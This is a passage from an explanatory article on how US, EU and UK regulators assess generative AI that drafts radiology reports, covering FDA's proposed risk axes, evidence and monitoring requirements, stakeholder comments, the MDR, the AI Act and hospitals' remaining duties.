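| "Recommend urgent CT for suspected aortic injury" | Information that directs an action | Severe |
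| "Right lower lobe pneumonia", for a radiologist to sign | Supervised action, if a drafted diagnosis counts as assigning one | Moderate to severe |
| "No acute abnormality", released without a radiologist's signature | Fully autonomous action | Severe if there is a collapsed lung |

One product can produce all of these outputs in a morning. To get a single rating, its maker would have to use the riskiest output within the intended use. For an emergency department, that rating would be severe consequences under a clinician's supervision. Restricting the tool to routine follow-up radiographs might lower the consequence rating, while removing the radiologist's signature would raise the independence rating to its highest level.

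A falsely normal draft deserves as much concern as a false alarm because, even without containing an instruction, it can lead the treating team to do nothing. Innolitics reports that FDA would count both failures to escalate and unnecessary escalation. Supervision also protects patients less than its place on the axis suggests. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they used AI than when they read unaided. A maker that relies on radiologists to catch errors should have to show how many they catch.

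The FDA compares the evaluation it is considering to the training of doctors, who take exams and then practise under supervision. Eglovitch reports that the agency thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. The maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, and clinical confirmation would follow.

Innolitics lists ten elements from which the device maker and FDA would select those that suit the device. For a report-drafting tool, the relevant ones include consistency over repeated runs and reworded inputs, performance in different groups of patients, and false confidence. FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated or contain unrepresentative cases. It would also want the people or models that mark the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Harrison.ai's mock radiology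 examination would not meet that condition because the company chose the marker.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour: tests on stored patient data, shadow deployment, encounters with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgement of real cases, and a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. But for draft reports, neither stored data nor shadow deployment can show whether radiologists correct errors in the drafts, so a study of radiologists using them will probably be needed.

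To judge whether a device performs well enough, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Depending on the intended use, the test might instead assess a clinician using the device.

Whether a device passes can depend heavily on the comparator. AIRead outperformed the Seoul hospital's own reports, most of them written by residents, but it might not have outperformed a panel of specialists. A device could also meet a median standard and still be worse than every radiologist at a hospital where all of them are better than the median.

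The required number of cases depends on how much worse than the comparator a device may be. Suppose radiologists make a clinically significant error in a share p of reports, and FDA would accept an increase of up to d. If the device makes no real difference, the number of reports needed in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

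With an error rate of 5%, n is about 1,860 for a margin of two percentage points and about 7,450 for a margin of one point. Northwestern's blinded comparison was far too small for either margin. The FDA acknowledges the difficulty and asks for advice on sample sizes.

FDA also asks whether it could accept less certainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The maker could also describe planned updates in a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new application for each.

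Innolitics thinks the paper's most valuable idea is to rely less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The first point is sound for software that changes often. But this approach would save Innolitics' clients money while exposing patients treated in the first months to more risk.

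Monitoring is also slow to detect rare errors. If clinicians review 300 drafts and find no dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At a hospital system the size of Northwestern, which takes about 1,220 radiographs a day, a 1% rate would mean about 12 dangerous drafts a day. Monitoring works better for common problems that show up quickly, such as a sudden rise in edits after an update.

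Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Earlier FDA guidance allowed some questions about a device's effectiveness to be answered after sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. A pilot called TEMPO will provide some experience. According to MedTech Dive, it exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant offers therapy through an AI voice agent. The pilot's results may not apply to radiology, where the patient never sees the draft and so can't report that it was wrong.

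Many device makers will build on another company's model. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to this file in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any device use. Developers that sell mainly to the general public have little reason to take part, and FDA asks what would make the file useful.

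### The comments

The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering widely different advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is persuasive for errors that come from the model, but less so for errors that come from the hospital, such as sending the model the wrong patient's history or leaving radiologists too little time to check its output. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals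 should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. The draft-report example partly supports this request, because the same sentence could count as information or as a supervised diagnosis. The Chamber also worries that if a small change of wording moved a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

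The Chamber also argues that the axes should guide how much evidence FDA asks for but should not unofficially replace the legal device classes. US law sorts devices into Class I, II and III by risk, and a position on the grid does not yet correspond to any of these classes. Covington finds it unclear how the axes relate to the classes.

For testing, the Chamber prefers measuring performance on defined tasks to making broad claims of "competency". The two approaches may differ less than they seem to, since FDA would choose the benchmark elements to fit the intended use. The word still matters in marketing, because a hospital might take "competent in chest radiography" to mean much more than accurate on the findings the maker tested.

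Some of the dispute predates the paper. After the 2024 advisory meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Pressure to loosen the rules for simpler software also continues. The American College of Radiology (2026) commented in February on a petition to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) notification. A full exemption would remove FDA's review before sale for much of the imaging AI that hospitals now buy.

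### Transparency in health records

Separate US rules cover electronic health records. A rule that took effect in January 2025 required companies with certified record software to show users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, training data, external validation and fairness tests. Clinicians could look these up much as they would consult the leaflet that comes with a drug.

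The rule was always a poor fit for draft reports because it applied to tools that the record company supplied, while a hospital may buy its drafting software from a radiology company and connect it to the reporting program. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. Procurement staff and governance committees can use the lists the rule requires, although supporters of the change can argue that few clinicians read them and that compiling them is expensive. A hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract, whatever happens to the rule.

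### Two laws in the European Union

In the European Union, a report-drafting tool comes under both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. Under the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A literal reading could put many chest radiograph tools in the higher classes, since missing a collapsed lung can kill. A tool's classification therefore depends heavily on the maker's statement of intended use.

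Before a product in any of these classes can carry a CE mark, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must check the maker's work. The maker must show in a clinical evaluation that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It can sometimes use data from an equivalent device, but unlike a 510(k) applicant, it cannot meet the legal test by showing equivalence alone. Once the device is on sale, the maker must collect performance data and update the evaluation.

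The AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. The maker doesn't need a second certificate, because the notified body can examine both sets of requirements together. The AI Act adds three duties that bear directly on problems described earlier:

- **Data.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places for which the maker intends the system. The maker must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.
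- **Transparency.** The instructions must tell the hospital how accurate the system is, when it is likely to fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.
- **Human oversight.** The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act names automation bias as a tendency that they must be able to stay aware of.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties, such as a minimum sensitivity or a maximum performance gap between men and women. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their delays were a main reason for postponing the duties. The oversight rule is particularly hard to test, because an on-screen warning about automation bias might satisfy an auditor without making radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice.

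The Act requires the hospital itself to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended use.

Under Regulation 2026/1744, the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for triaging emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027. A device on sale before the duties apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, which gives makers some incentive to launch early and then change little.

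Other parts of the Act apply sooner. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models technical information about what they can and can't do, with some exceptions for open models. FDA's proposed file, by contrast, would be voluntary. Since August 2026, companies whose systems generate text have had to mark it as artificially generated in a machine-readable way, with a grace period for older systems and an exception for routine editing aids. It is less clear what should happen to the mark once a radiologist has rewritten half of a draft report and signed it.

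In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the MDR so that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Device makers have long complained that they must prove similar things under both laws. But the MDR has no equally specific rules on representative training data or automation bias, which are particular concerns with these models, so removing the duties without replacing them would weaken protection.

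### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works mainly from device regulations from 2002. These still place some software in class I that the EU places in class IIa or higher. Makers of class I software declare compliance themselves, without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, so a maker may already have been through the stricter European process. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

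The MHRA has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose. Software sold for drafting radiology reports clearly has such a purpose.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA has instead run a test programme called AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work out how to produce evidence for products that don't fit the old rules well. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to meet more detailed requirements for monitoring their devices after sale and reporting serious incidents.

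### What is left to the hospital

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual proof before sale | Equivalence to an existing device | Clinical evaluation of benefit and risk | Compliance with the 2002 rules, or a CE mark |
| Who checks it | FDA | Notified body | The maker for class I, an outside body for higher classes |
| Rules specific to AI | FDA can approve planned updates in advance | AI Act, with high-risk duties from August 2028 | None in general law |
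| Main duties of the hospital | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | The same kind of reporting under national rules, plus oversight and logs under the AI Act | In England, assess and record clinical risks under NHS standards |

The EU requires the most on paper, but its extra duties for AI devices are not yet in force, and it is unknown how strictly notified bodies will apply them. The US has the weaker legal test for most imaging software, but FDA has authorised no report-drafting device under that test, so American patients are not necessarily less protected today. DeepHealth uses one underlying model for its American and European products, but a company may sell different functions in the two markets, so a hospital can't assume that a CE mark and a US clearance cover the same findings.

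No regulator tests the product on a particular hospital's patients, with its scanners and reporting software. The Joint Commission's voluntary certification doesn't involve testing the product either. A clearance also doesn't show how carefully the hospital's radiologists will check the drafts in the second year of use.

The hospital also has to keep to the tool's intended use. If a maker offers a tool for frontal chest radiographs of adults, the evidence behind its clearance does not cover children, even if the software accepts their images. A hospital that builds its own tool, as Northwestern did, takes on much of the maker's work. Under the MDR, an EU hospital may make a device for its own patients if it runs a suitable quality system, keeps the device within its own legal entity, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Once a company sells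 a CE-marked tool that drafts reports as well as the hospital's own, the last condition will be much harder to meet.
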